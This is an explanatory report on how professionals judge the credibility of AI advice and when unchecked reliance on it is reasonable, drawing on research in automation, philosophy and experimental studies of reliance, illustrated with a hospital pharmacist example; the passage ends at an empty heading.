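# Believable AI recommendations and blind trust in professional work

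## What credibility, trust, reliance and blind trust mean

Professionals in medicine, law, finance, software and other fields now take advice from AI systems, which suggest diagnoses, draft contract clauses or flag suspicious payments. Some of these systems do one narrow task, while others are large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large collections of text and answer in written language. The quality of the advice should determine whether a professional acts on it, but many other things also influence her decision, including how believable the advice looks and how much time she has. Researchers in communication studies, philosophy and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have examined these questions, but they use the words credibility, trust and reliance in overlapping and sometimes conflicting senses.

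Suppose an AI system in a hospital's prescribing software recommends halving the dose of an antibiotic, on the grounds that the patient's kidneys are clearing the drug too slowly. The pharmacist can check this in a few minutes by comparing the latest blood results with a dosing reference. If she finds the recommendation believable, she might still check it, or she might approve it at once. If she doubts it, perhaps because the patient's kidneys were fine last week, she might leave the dose as it was. She might also approve the lower dose despite her doubts, because eleven prescriptions are waiting and the software requires a written reason for every override.

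The pharmacist can believe the recommendation and check it, believe it without checking, doubt and reject it, or doubt it but follow it anyway. If someone asked her how convincing she found the advice, her answers would not distinguish the first two cases. The first, second and fourth would all appear as approvals in a log if the check supported the recommendation, although nobody looked at the blood results in the second or fourth. None of these distinctions establishes whether halving the dose was correct.

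### Credibility and its two errors

*Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999) defines credibility as believability and, following research in psychology and communication that began in the 1950s, treats it as a perception. This account predates today's AI systems but fits these cases well. On this view, software is credible only in the eyes of a particular user, and two users can disagree about its credibility without either misreading the product. The judgement has two main components: expertise, meaning how knowledgeable and competent the source seems, and trustworthiness, meaning how truthful, unbiased and well-intentioned it seems. The pharmacist may consider the software competent in pharmacology and still suspect that the hospital tuned it to save money on drugs.

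Tseng and Fogg use "trustworthiness" for part of the impression a person forms of a system. Writers on automation and AI more often use it to mean how far a system actually deserves to be relied on, which is what it means in the rest of this report.

Tseng and Fogg also listed situations in which credibility does not matter. One is using a pocket calculator, because users do not consider that it might be biased or incompetent. They gave this example little attention, but some unchecked acceptance of AI advice may be similar, with the professional accepting the advice without ever considering whether it is credible.

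Tseng and Fogg describe four possible sources of belief when a computer's credibility is at issue. One is presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions. An accountant may assume that software is objective because it has no stake in the answer, while a colleague who has read about invented citations may assume that anything from a chatbot is suspect. Researchers before 1999 had written freely of the computer's "aura of objectivity", but Tseng and Fogg found no solid evidence that people rated computers as more credible than human experts.

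Reputed credibility comes from third parties. In one experiment they describe, people found a technology labelled "specialist" more credible than one labelled "generalist", though only the label differed. Lawyers today might similarly find a product sold as legal AI more credible than a general chatbot, even when both run on the same model.

Surface credibility is how believable something seems on simple inspection. In 1999, the evidence concerned cool colours and balanced page layouts. In an LLM's answer, the surface features are fluent prose, a confident structure and references. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise LLM answers in real conversations, cites experimental work in which citations raised people's trust even when the cited material gave weak support. Citations give readers a way to check an answer, but they can also make checking feel unnecessary.

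Finally, experienced credibility comes from first-hand use. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a diary and interview study of people who turned to generative AI for emotional support, 11 participants came to trust it more by confirming what it told them. One said an answer was "almost similar to what the doctor told me". The study covers personal use, but a radiologist who compares an AI system's readings with her own for six months is doing the same thing more thoroughly.

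Tseng and Fogg wanted designers to aim above all for credibility of this last kind, which is the most likely to reflect a system's real quality. But it depends on users finding out about errors. In their example, users notice when a spell-checker flags correct words, and their opinion of it drops. A pharmacist who approves doses without checking them gets no such correction unless a patient is visibly harmed, so after months without incident she may believe the system has a good track record, even though nobody has recorded how often it was right. Wrongly rejecting a system is just as hard to undo, because users who decide that a product is not credible tend to stop using it and so have no further experience with it that could change their minds.

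People can misjudge whether to believe a product in two ways. They make a gullibility error when they believe a product they should not, and an incredulity error when they reject information or services that would have been useful.

| | The user believes it | The user does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **It deserves belief** | Warranted belief | Incredulity error |
| **It does not deserve belief** | Gullibility error | Warranted doubt |

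The definition of credibility covers only how believable a system seems. To tell whether that perception is mistaken, and so to identify the two errors in the table, we also need to measure the system's trustworthiness on the task, which requires knowing the right answers.

According to Tseng and Fogg, people without expertise in a subject lean towards gullibility and experts towards incredulity. Schools and libraries already taught people to guard against gullibility, but no outside group worked on incredulity, so that was left to the designers of computer products. Tseng and Fogg wanted designers to reduce incredulity errors without increasing gullibility errors. This is difficult because making all advice more believable reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and a user believes 80% of them with no ability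 to tell which are right. She disbelieves 18 right ones and believes 8 wrong ones. If a more persuasive interface raises her belief to 90%, she disbelieves 9 right ones and believes 9 wrong ones. Her total errors fall from 26 to 18, but if one wrong dose does more harm than several needless refusals, she may well be worse off. Only something that helps her tell right recommendations from wrong ones can meet Tseng and Fogg's aim.

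### Trust, and what stands between trust and reliance

Credibility can easily describe a single message, while trust usually extends beyond one. The Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab's *What Makes a Website Credible?*, a set of slides by Fogg, treats the two terms as similar but different in meaning, and notes that phrases such as "trust the information" and "accept the advice" really refer to credibility. The usual starting point for defining trust is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and automated machinery. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

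That definition calls trust an attitude. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour. The pharmacist's opinion of this particular recommendation is one of the beliefs at the start. Her workload, her confidence in her own judgement, and the effort of using the system or of doing without it all affect whether her trust leads to reliance. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance.

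Mayer, Davis and Schoorman gave a rival definition in 1995, in which trust is an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us*, a paper proposing a simple model of trust in AI, connects the two definitions. In its model, a person weighs trust as an attitude against the perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention. The pharmacist can hold one steady opinion of the software and still approve its advice on a vitamin supplement while checking its advice on a newborn's antibiotic. In these terms, trust is blind when the person no longer considers the risk.

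Some philosophers would object to the idea of trusting software, and *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) sets out their case. For Annette Baier, trust is reliance on another's good will towards oneself rather than on their dependable habits. For Russell Hardin, it requires a belief that the other person's interests include one's own. An AI system does not seem to have the right sort of motives, so on either account people can rely on it but cannot properly trust it. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) also finds it unclear what "trusting" an AI adds to relying on it. The objection is strong against anyone who expects loyalty from a product. It is weaker against Lee and See's definition, which requires only that a person expect help towards a goal, because people plainly have such expectations of machines and act on them.

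Trust and reliance were moderately related in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment. Participants' trust in the AI system correlated with their agreement with its advice (r = 0.425) and accounted for about 18% of the variation. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper also reports negative correlations within separate explanation conditions. More clearly, people who trusted the system less made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust could as easily have led that person to reject the advice without checking it.

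People may also rely on a source they doubt. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who trusted human experts more than AI but used AI more. They complained of its invented facts and weak mathematics, but it was available at night and they could make mistakes in front of it without embarrassment. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. Professionals in a hospital or law firm have their own reasons for following advice they doubt, such as deadlines or an employer's instructions, but what makes them trust a source would still differ from what makes them use it. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) found a smaller gap of this kind in AI-mediated financial advice. Participants who were familiar with a scenario intended to rely more on the advice, while familiarity had a weaker association with trust. The effect was slight and concerned stated intentions, not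 actual financial decisions.

Lee and See also define three standard terms for how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. If an LLM summarises patient notes well but miscalculates doses, its users need high functional specificity, because a single level of trust will be wrong for at least one of the two tasks.

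A pharmacist with well-calibrated trust may know that the software is right 94 times in 100, but not which six recommendations are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, examines the narrower idea of appropriate reliance, which means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Researchers measure it with several competing formulas.

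### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Engineers met these problems in cockpits and control rooms well before office workers did. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined three terms for them. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or bad decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and false alarms are a common cause. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it, and it can promote both misuse and disuse. The pharmacist who doubts the software but follows it because overriding takes too long is arguably dealing with the effects of abuse, and teaching her about trust would help little.

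Trusting automation too much or too little can have serious consequences. Lee and See describe how the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits.

Automation bias is one way misuse arises. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied it in airline-style cockpits, use the term for errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong automated directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence, as when the pharmacist approves a wrong dose recommended by the antibiotic software. In an error of omission, a person misses a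 problem because the automation did not flag it, as when the software gives no warning about a dangerous drug combination and the pharmacist fails to notice it. An error of omission can happen even when the pharmacist has received no advice to believe or doubt.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on joint work with Mosier, describes an experiment that shows both errors and gives a clear case of people following advice they doubted. Eighty undergraduates operated a simplified flight simulator, half of them with an automated monitoring aid. Skitka told the aided students that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges and map were always right, and all of them recalled afterwards that the instruments were accurate. The aid gave no prompt on six of 100 events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these, against 0.18 for the unaided students. The aid also issued six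 directives that the instruments contradicted. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the students underestimated the aid, guessing that its directives were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. A person who rates an aid at 82% does not deeply distrust it, but she has good reason to prefer instruments that she knows to be perfect. The students were also steering with a joystick throughout, so divided attention may explain part of the result. A student in a simulator has less at stake than a pilot, although Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in a companion study of two-person crews of pilots. Average performance was better with the aid, since aided students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and the others to about 84, but a new kind of error also appeared.

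### Overreliance and blind trust

Overreliance now usually has a narrower meaning than misuse had in 1997. Raees and Papangelis define it as accepting incorrect AI advice, and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. These terms describe outcomes, not how the person reached the decision, and they apply only once somebody knows the right answer.

Blind trust is a disposition to accept the system's advice without checking it, whatever the stakes or the contrary evidence. One approval cannot show that someone has this disposition. Questionnaires about general attitudes may not show it either, because a person can speak warmly of machines and still watch them closely. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%, the opposite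 of what one would expect from their scores.

People sometimes accept an AI's output without checking it because they already agree with it, rather than because they trust the system in general. According to *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, earlier research found that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinize its reasoning less. A lawyer who already thinks the deadline for a claim has passed may check an AI memo line by line if it disagrees with her, but accept it unchecked if it agrees, because she trusts her own judgment more than the system.

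Credibility is a judgement about advice, reliance is an act, overreliance is an outcome, and blind trust is a disposition. Each can occur without the others. Suppose the pharmacist checks the halved dose against the blood results and the reference, and everything agrees, but the laboratory has mixed up two patients' samples. If she accepts the wrong advice, that is overreliance, even though she checked it carefully. Her colleague approves everything the software proposes. If the software is right 94 times in 100, he will be too, and on most days his record will look as good as hers. To find out whether he trusts the software blindly, someone would have to see what he does when the patient is a newborn, or when the blood results on his screen contradict the recommendation.

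## When accepting advice without checking is reasonable

Like her seemingly careless colleague who approves every prescription, the pharmacist who checks takes a great deal on trust. She compares the halved dose with the blood results and a dosing reference, but she does not rerun the blood test or repeat the clinical trials behind the reference. She would not have time to do that for even one prescription during her shift. Trust is therefore not blind just because it is unchecked, and philosophers who study how people learn from one another have tried to work out when unchecked trust is reasonable.

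### Depending on experts

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts from things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his carburettor was making his car stall. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short". He argues that a person can have good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for it. Knowing that the other person has done the necessary research, for instance, adds nothing to the evidence for the claim itself, so a chain of people relying on one another has to end with somebody who has that evidence.

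A person taking expert advice may be unable to do the research behind it, judge its quality or even follow it. Hardwig thinks the person's belief can still be rational, and that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because someone who insisted on it everywhere would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Asking a second expert about the first is sensible, but the person then relies on the second expert too. Kappel (2014) also argues in *Believing on Trust* that trust can give a person justified belief and even knowledge.

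Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 charmed-particle events. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups in different places then analysed the pictures. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper.

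Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to her than to another expert, who can test the argument directly. A patient should therefore worry more than the pharmacist about whether the hospital tuned its software to save money, because the pharmacist can look up the dose.

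That difference limits how far Hardwig's argument excuses professionals who accept AI advice unchecked. The argument is strongest when a person cannot check the advice, as when a doctor receives a risk score that a model computed from thousands of image features. The pharmacist has the training and the blood results but lacks the time. Hardwig's argument also covers lack of time, but it does not help her choose which of twelve prescriptions to check.

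An AI system also may not be able to take the place of A. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* points out that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present-day AI systems probably lack. This may not matter much for the pharmacist. People rely on thermometers, which have no such intention, provided that someone has tested them.

### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

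The philosopher Linda Zagzebski went further than Hardwig in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* ("epistemic" means concerning knowledge and belief). She argues that if a person judges, as conscientiously as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working the matter out herself, the authority's belief replaces her own reasons. She still has those reasons but no longer weighs them, much as a driver stops at a red light without weighing her hurry against the fine. Philosophers call this preemption. The person's own judgement still comes first, since *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski, 2017) holds that our only final test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything else in our minds.

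The main support for preemption is an argument about track records from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. As an invented example, suppose that in 1,000 decisions about whether to change a dose, the software is right 940 times and the pharmacist, working alone, 850 times, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree about 192 times, with the software right in 141 of those cases and the pharmacist in 51. If she has no way to tell which disagreements she is right about, siding with herself reduces the number of decisions she can expect to get right, so she does best by always following the software.

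Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects both preemption and this argument for it. Zagzebski had said that a doctor who prescribed 4,000 pills an hour would lose her standing as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient can recognise such advice as absurd only by weighing it against what she already knows, which preemption rules out. Lackey also warns that someone who sets her own evidence aside for years will have little to fall back on if she stops believing the authority.

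Lackey objects to the track record argument by pointing out that people could follow an authority every time simply by giving its view very heavy weight. Better still, they could follow it except when they have strong evidence that it is wrong. In the invented example, if the pharmacist overrides the software only in the 40 cases where the blood results plainly contradict it, and she is right in 35 of them, the two together get 970 of the 1,000 decisions right, more than either gets alone. Raz's conclusion holds only for people who have no other relevant information, and professionals usually have some.

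Lackey thinks everyone should treat experts as advisors, weighing their testimony with the other evidence as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses on both sides. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a version of the authority view against her criticisms, so philosophers have not settled the matter.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both positions to AI. He sees the appeal of replacing one's own reasons with the output of a system that reliably does better, especially since some narrow systems do not tire or become inconsistent. But he thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. Users may assume that a system with a good statistical record has already considered whatever they know. Human experts often show doubt by hesitating, and Lange thinks AI systems give no such signs. This is less true of LLMs, which can express doubt in words. A doctor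 who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output has no other reasoning to replace it.

Lange's alternative is for users to defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but to withhold or reconsider that deference in four circumstances:

- The question falls outside the area in which the system has proved itself, as when the patient is a newborn and the developers tested the software only on adults.
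- There is evidence of bias or of recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent information that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a patient's remark that he stopped taking another drug yesterday.

In practice this is closer to preemption than it first appears, because a user who finds none of the four conditions defers. The difference is that she has to stay alert and know enough to notice them. Lange hopes this would also keep professional skills from fading, but he argues for it without testing it. He thinks few current AI systems deserve such deference, and names rigorously validated medical imaging tools among those that come close. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that high accuracy gives an AI system genuine expertise or obliges people to rely on it.

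### Trust as not asking

Weighing every piece of advice takes effort. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a kind of trust that avoids this effort. A novice climber worries about the rope she relies on, while an experienced climber relies on hers without thinking about it and can concentrate on the climb. For Nguyen, only the experienced climber fully trusts her rope, because she is disposed both to accept that it will hold and to brush aside questions about whether it will. This is narrower than Lee and See's definition of trust, under which a pharmacist who expects the software to help her can trust it and still question every dose.

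Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, but one that strong enough evidence can overturn. He compares it to an intention. Someone who has decided where to eat tonight does not reconsider because her appetite changes slightly, but she does if the restaurant catches fire. A climber who would keep using a visibly frayed rope has blind trust, which is worse than the attitude Nguyen describes.

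He also distinguishes doubting a source in general from doubting what it says on a particular occasion. A psychologist who studies the failings of memory still trusts her own memory when she turns up for an appointment she remembers making. Similarly, a lawyer may sincerely say that LLMs make mistakes and then accept every answer she gets from one.

Nguyen's examples include search engines and social networks, and he describes one form of gullibility as building new technology into one's thinking too readily. Not questioning a tool makes a person faster by removing checks, which also lets errors through. The tool may also change without its users knowing. If a developer updates an LLM, a professional's good experience with the old version may be a poor guide to the new one. Nguyen does not say how good the evidence should be before a person stops questioning a tool. To decide that, we need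 to know something about how trust arises and how much harm errors do.

### Warranted trust and the cost of checking

*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) notes that users' trust does not automatically follow a system's trustworthiness. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, 2020) calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. Suppose two pharmacists trust an accurate dosing system, one because the hospital tested it on 2,000 old prescriptions and the other because its screens look professional. Only the first pharmacist's trust is warranted, though both may trust the system equally strongly and their trust may match its trustworthiness equally well. If an update made the software worse, a new test would lower the first pharmacist's trust, while the other would continue to trust it as before.

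According to Jacovi, warranted trust can come from either the system's reasoning, if the user can see that it is sound, or its behaviour, such as its results on past cases. Jacovi also treats trust as a belief that a particular contract will hold, whether or not anyone has written it down. The hospital's test might support trust that the software adjusts adult doses correctly for kidney function, but it would not support trust in its advice about newborns.

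Even warranted trust leaves the pharmacist to decide whether to check a given recommendation. A check pays when

chance of error × share of errors the check catches × loss from an accepted error > cost of the check.

As an invented example, suppose a check takes 4 minutes and catches 80% of errors. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a check catches an error 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.8), so checking is worthwhile only if the loss from an accepted error exceeds 100 minutes (4 ÷ 0.04). If 20% are wrong, the threshold is 25 minutes.

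| Recommendations that are wrong | Errors the check catches | Cost of the check | The check pays if an accepted error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 4 minutes | 500 minutes |
| 5% | 80% | 4 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 20% | 80% | 4 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 20% | 10% | 4 minutes | 200 minutes |

An error in the summary of an internal meeting might take 15 minutes to correct, so on these figures a 4-minute check isn't worth making, even if a fifth of the summaries contain an error. A wrong antibiotic dose can do a patient far more harm than the loss of 100 minutes, although minutes are a crude measure of harm. Treating all AI advice with the same suspicion would therefore waste time, and trusting it all equally would be dangerous. The last row shows that a weak check may not be worth making even when errors are common. For instance, the pharmacist's own check cannot catch mixed-up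 blood samples.

The formula leaves out the harm checking can do when a tired pharmacist rejects correct advice. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, and she rejects 2% of the correct ones and wastes 30 minutes each time, the average time per check, including this waste, rises from 4 minutes to about 4.6. The threshold then rises from 100 minutes to about 114.

She also needs some idea of the error rate, which she can't get by approving everything. Suppose she checks 20 randomly chosen recommendations, which takes 80 minutes, and catches 80% of the errors. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, she has a 44% chance of finding no errors. If 20% are wrong, that chance is only 3%. Finding none would therefore be good evidence against the higher rate, but it wouldn't prove that the software is excellent. A few such checks can be worthwhile even when none would be justified on its own, because they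 inform all her later decisions.

### Why good prose is no reason to skip a check

A professional may try to save time by checking only the answers that look doubtful. Whether this works depends on whether wrong answers look different from right ones. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, can be written in terms of odds:

odds of error after seeing a cue = odds of error before × (how often wrong answers show the cue ÷ how often right answers show it).

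Suppose an LLM gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and 95% of both the right and the wrong answers are fluent. Then 76 right answers and 19 wrong ones are fluent, so the chance that a fluent answer is wrong is 19 in 95, or 20%, the same as for all 100 answers. The fraction in the formula equals one, so fluency doesn't change the estimated chance of error, and checking is still worthwhile whenever accepting a wrong answer would waste more than 25 minutes.

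Now suppose the answers are recommended doses, and that 90% of the right ones but only 30% of the wrong ones fall within the normal range in the dosing reference. Among 100 recommendations, 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones will be within the range, so the chance of error for these falls to about 8%. If the pharmacist's check still catches 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 65 minutes, and she has a reason to check fewer of these recommendations. She should be a little careful, because the remaining errors may be the hardest to catch.

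We need evidence to know how often a particular system's wrong answers are fluent. If an LLM wrote worse when it was wrong, its prose would be a useful warning. But professionals may have learned to treat fluency as a sign of competence by dealing with people, who often write more clearly about what they understand. When we cannot tell which of two experts is more reliable, Lackey suggests looking at who explains things more clearly or is more open-minded. An LLM can explain a wrong answer clearly and patiently, so these qualities may also be poor guides to its accuracy, even if they help us understand its advice.

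Accepting advice without checking is blind when a person would do it regardless of the error rate, the stakes or contrary evidence. The colleague who approves everything may have a good reason to do so if he knows that the hospital tests the software every month, provided that he would look more closely when the stakes were high or he saw contrary evidence.

### Whether responsibility rules out unchecked acceptance

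Someone might object that this calculation leaves out the pharmacist's responsibility for the prescription, which she cannot hand to software, even software more accurate than she is. Courts and regulators have their own rules about liability, but the objection is also about what a professional owes the people she serves.

Lackey gives the example of Matilda, an oncologist who is off work when a patient's scans arrive. A very competent colleague reviews them but only has time to tell her the diagnosis, pancreatic cancer, which Matilda passes on to the patient. The diagnosis is correct, and Lackey accepts that Matilda can know this. But she argues that Matilda should not have stated it flatly as an expert, because she could not answer questions about it. A more accurate colleague would not have solved this problem, and neither would a more accurate AI system. Lange likewise holds that users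 remain ultimately responsible for what they believe, even when they defer to AI by default.

But being responsible for something does not usually mean checking every part of it. The 99 physicists put their names to results that none of them could have verified alone, and the head of a pharmacy is responsible for prescriptions that other people prepared. We can still expect them to have good reasons for relying on others. Unlike someone who trusts the software blindly, a pharmacist who leaves a recommendation unchecked can give such reasons if she knows how often the software is wrong, how much harm an error would do and what would have made her look more closely.

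This does not fully answer the objection. If a patient asks why his dose has been halved and the pharmacist replies that "the software is right 94 times in 100", he learns why she accepted the recommendation but nothing about his kidneys. She could honestly say that she has not reviewed the dose herself, but if he can reasonably expect her to explain it, she has to look at the blood results even when she is very unlikely to find an error. The formula leaves out this benefit of checking, which may well justify the 4 minutes on its own.

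A person can also look at the evidence to explain a decision without trying to overrule it. Raz's argument gives a less accurate person reason to be wary of overruling, but no reason to avoid looking at the evidence. Matilda could have delayed the appointment long enough to read the scans, kept her colleague's diagnosis, and answered the patient's questions.

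## How studies measure belief and reliance separately

Asking the pharmacist's colleague how much he trusts the software would not show whether he trusts it blindly, because he might still check its advice. Counting how often he does what it recommends would not show this either, because he might have chosen the same doses without it.

Few experiments record whether people check the advice, let alone whether they check more when the stakes are higher. But many measure what people think of the advice separately from what they do with it.

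### What a trust rating measures

Researchers who use questionnaires often want separate answers about trust and trustworthiness. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) examined whether users make this distinction. They published their research questions and hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Each of the 418 participants, all members of the British public, saw 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with an AI system's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was.

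The three ratings were almost interchangeable. Trust and trustworthiness correlated at 0.93, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy at 0.91, and trust and estimated accuracy at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Ventura and colleagues merged the trust and trustworthiness ratings in the rest of their analysis, and suggest that people may not reliably tell the concepts apart without guidance. But people may give similar ratings without confusing the concepts as much, because someone who knows only how accurate a system seems has little else to base trust on. If a professional also worries about the vendor's motives or her own liability, her three ratings might differ more.

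Afterwards, participants also filled in a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole. The researchers had divided the pictures into five sets, and the quality of the AI's predictions varied between them. The set a person saw explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings of individual predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. General trust scores therefore reflected very little of what people had just seen the system do.

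Ventura and colleagues then compared the ratings with the system's actual performance. They found no evidence that the two came closer together over the 15 cases. Telling people about the system's limitations beforehand made only small, inconsistent differences. Average trust in the predictions was close to the system's accuracy (the share of correct predictions in the cases people had seen), but not to other standard measures such as precision (the share of melanoma warnings that were correct). The researchers suspect that even the match with accuracy may be a coincidence. Nobody had to act on a prediction, so the study cannot show how the ratings relate to reliance.

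### Asking for an answer before the advice

Researchers can tell whether a person followed the AI or already agreed with it by asking for the person's own answer, showing the AI's advice, and then asking for a final answer. Of the 22 experimental studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequential design. Four showed the advice from the start, including some that used both designs.

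von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used the sequential design with 46 lay people, who judged from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They point out that when a person's first answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. Only disagreements are informative.

Suppose the pharmacist decides in 100 cases whether a dose needs changing, first alone and then with the software's advice. She and the software initially agree in 60 cases, and she keeps those answers. In 30 cases she is initially wrong and the software is right, and she switches to its answer in 21 of them. In the other 10 she is initially right and the software is wrong, and she keeps her own answer in 4.

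She switched to the software's answer in 27 of the 40 cases where they disagreed. Her final answers matched the software's in 87 of the 100 cases, which could look like blind trust, but that count includes 60 cases where she had already reached the same answer.

Raees and Papangelis found three ways of deciding which of these answers count as appropriate reliance. Ten of the studies took the traditional view, in which researchers look only at the advice and the final answer, and call it overreliance whenever a person ends up with the AI's wrong answer. Another 10 took the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The remaining two took the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

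| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases in the example | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 21 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial |
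| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental |
| Right | Right | Right | 55 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial |

The views differ most on the five cases in the top row. The pharmacist ended with the software's wrong answer, so under the traditional view she overrelied on it. But she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, so Schemmer and colleagues would not blame the software's influence. The patient's dose is wrong either way, but the distinction matters to a hospital that wants to know whether the software is misleading its staff or merely failing to correct them.

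Schemmer and colleagues summarise the disagreements in two ratios:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

The pharmacist's relative AI reliance is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70, and her relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40. Ideally both would be 1. A person who always follows the AI scores 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, and one who never follows it scores the reverse.

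The ratios need to be read together, because the pharmacist's 0.70 looks respectable on its own. Someone who sided with the software at random in 70% of disagreements would average 0.70 and 0.30. The pharmacist scores 0.70 and 0.40, so she is only slightly better than chance at telling when to side with the software.

A change that improves one ratio can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had an estimated 0.3% to 32.9% higher relative AI reliance than those who saw explanations listing the features behind the advice. But their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. The comparison groups differ, but we would expect this pattern if examples made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

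A single score that combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice can hide which of the two changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used such a score, and explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The score rose because participants followed right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

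The sequential design also has drawbacks. In her usual work, the pharmacist sees the recommendation along with the prescription and doesn't have to give her own answer first. Having to do so may make her think harder than usual, so an experiment could underestimate how readily she accepts advice on a busy day. Her first answers may also stop being independent of the AI. Von Felten and colleagues noticed in their study that repeated use of the AI could influence what people answered before seeing its next piece of advice. Someone who has learned to answer as the AI does will disagree with it less often, and both ratios will then leave out some of its influence.

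Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online for small payments, and only two used people with relevant experience of the field or of AI. The tasks included judging hotel reviews, identifying birds and solving mazes. Seven studies simulated the AI system instead of building one. Raees and Papangelis add that nearly all the measures assume a fixed right answer, which suits a yes-or-no decision about a dose much better than a memo from an LLM that is right on four points and wrong on a fifth. The review is good evidence about researchers' methods but offers little evidence about how pharmacists or lawyers behave.

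### Relying too often, or at the wrong times

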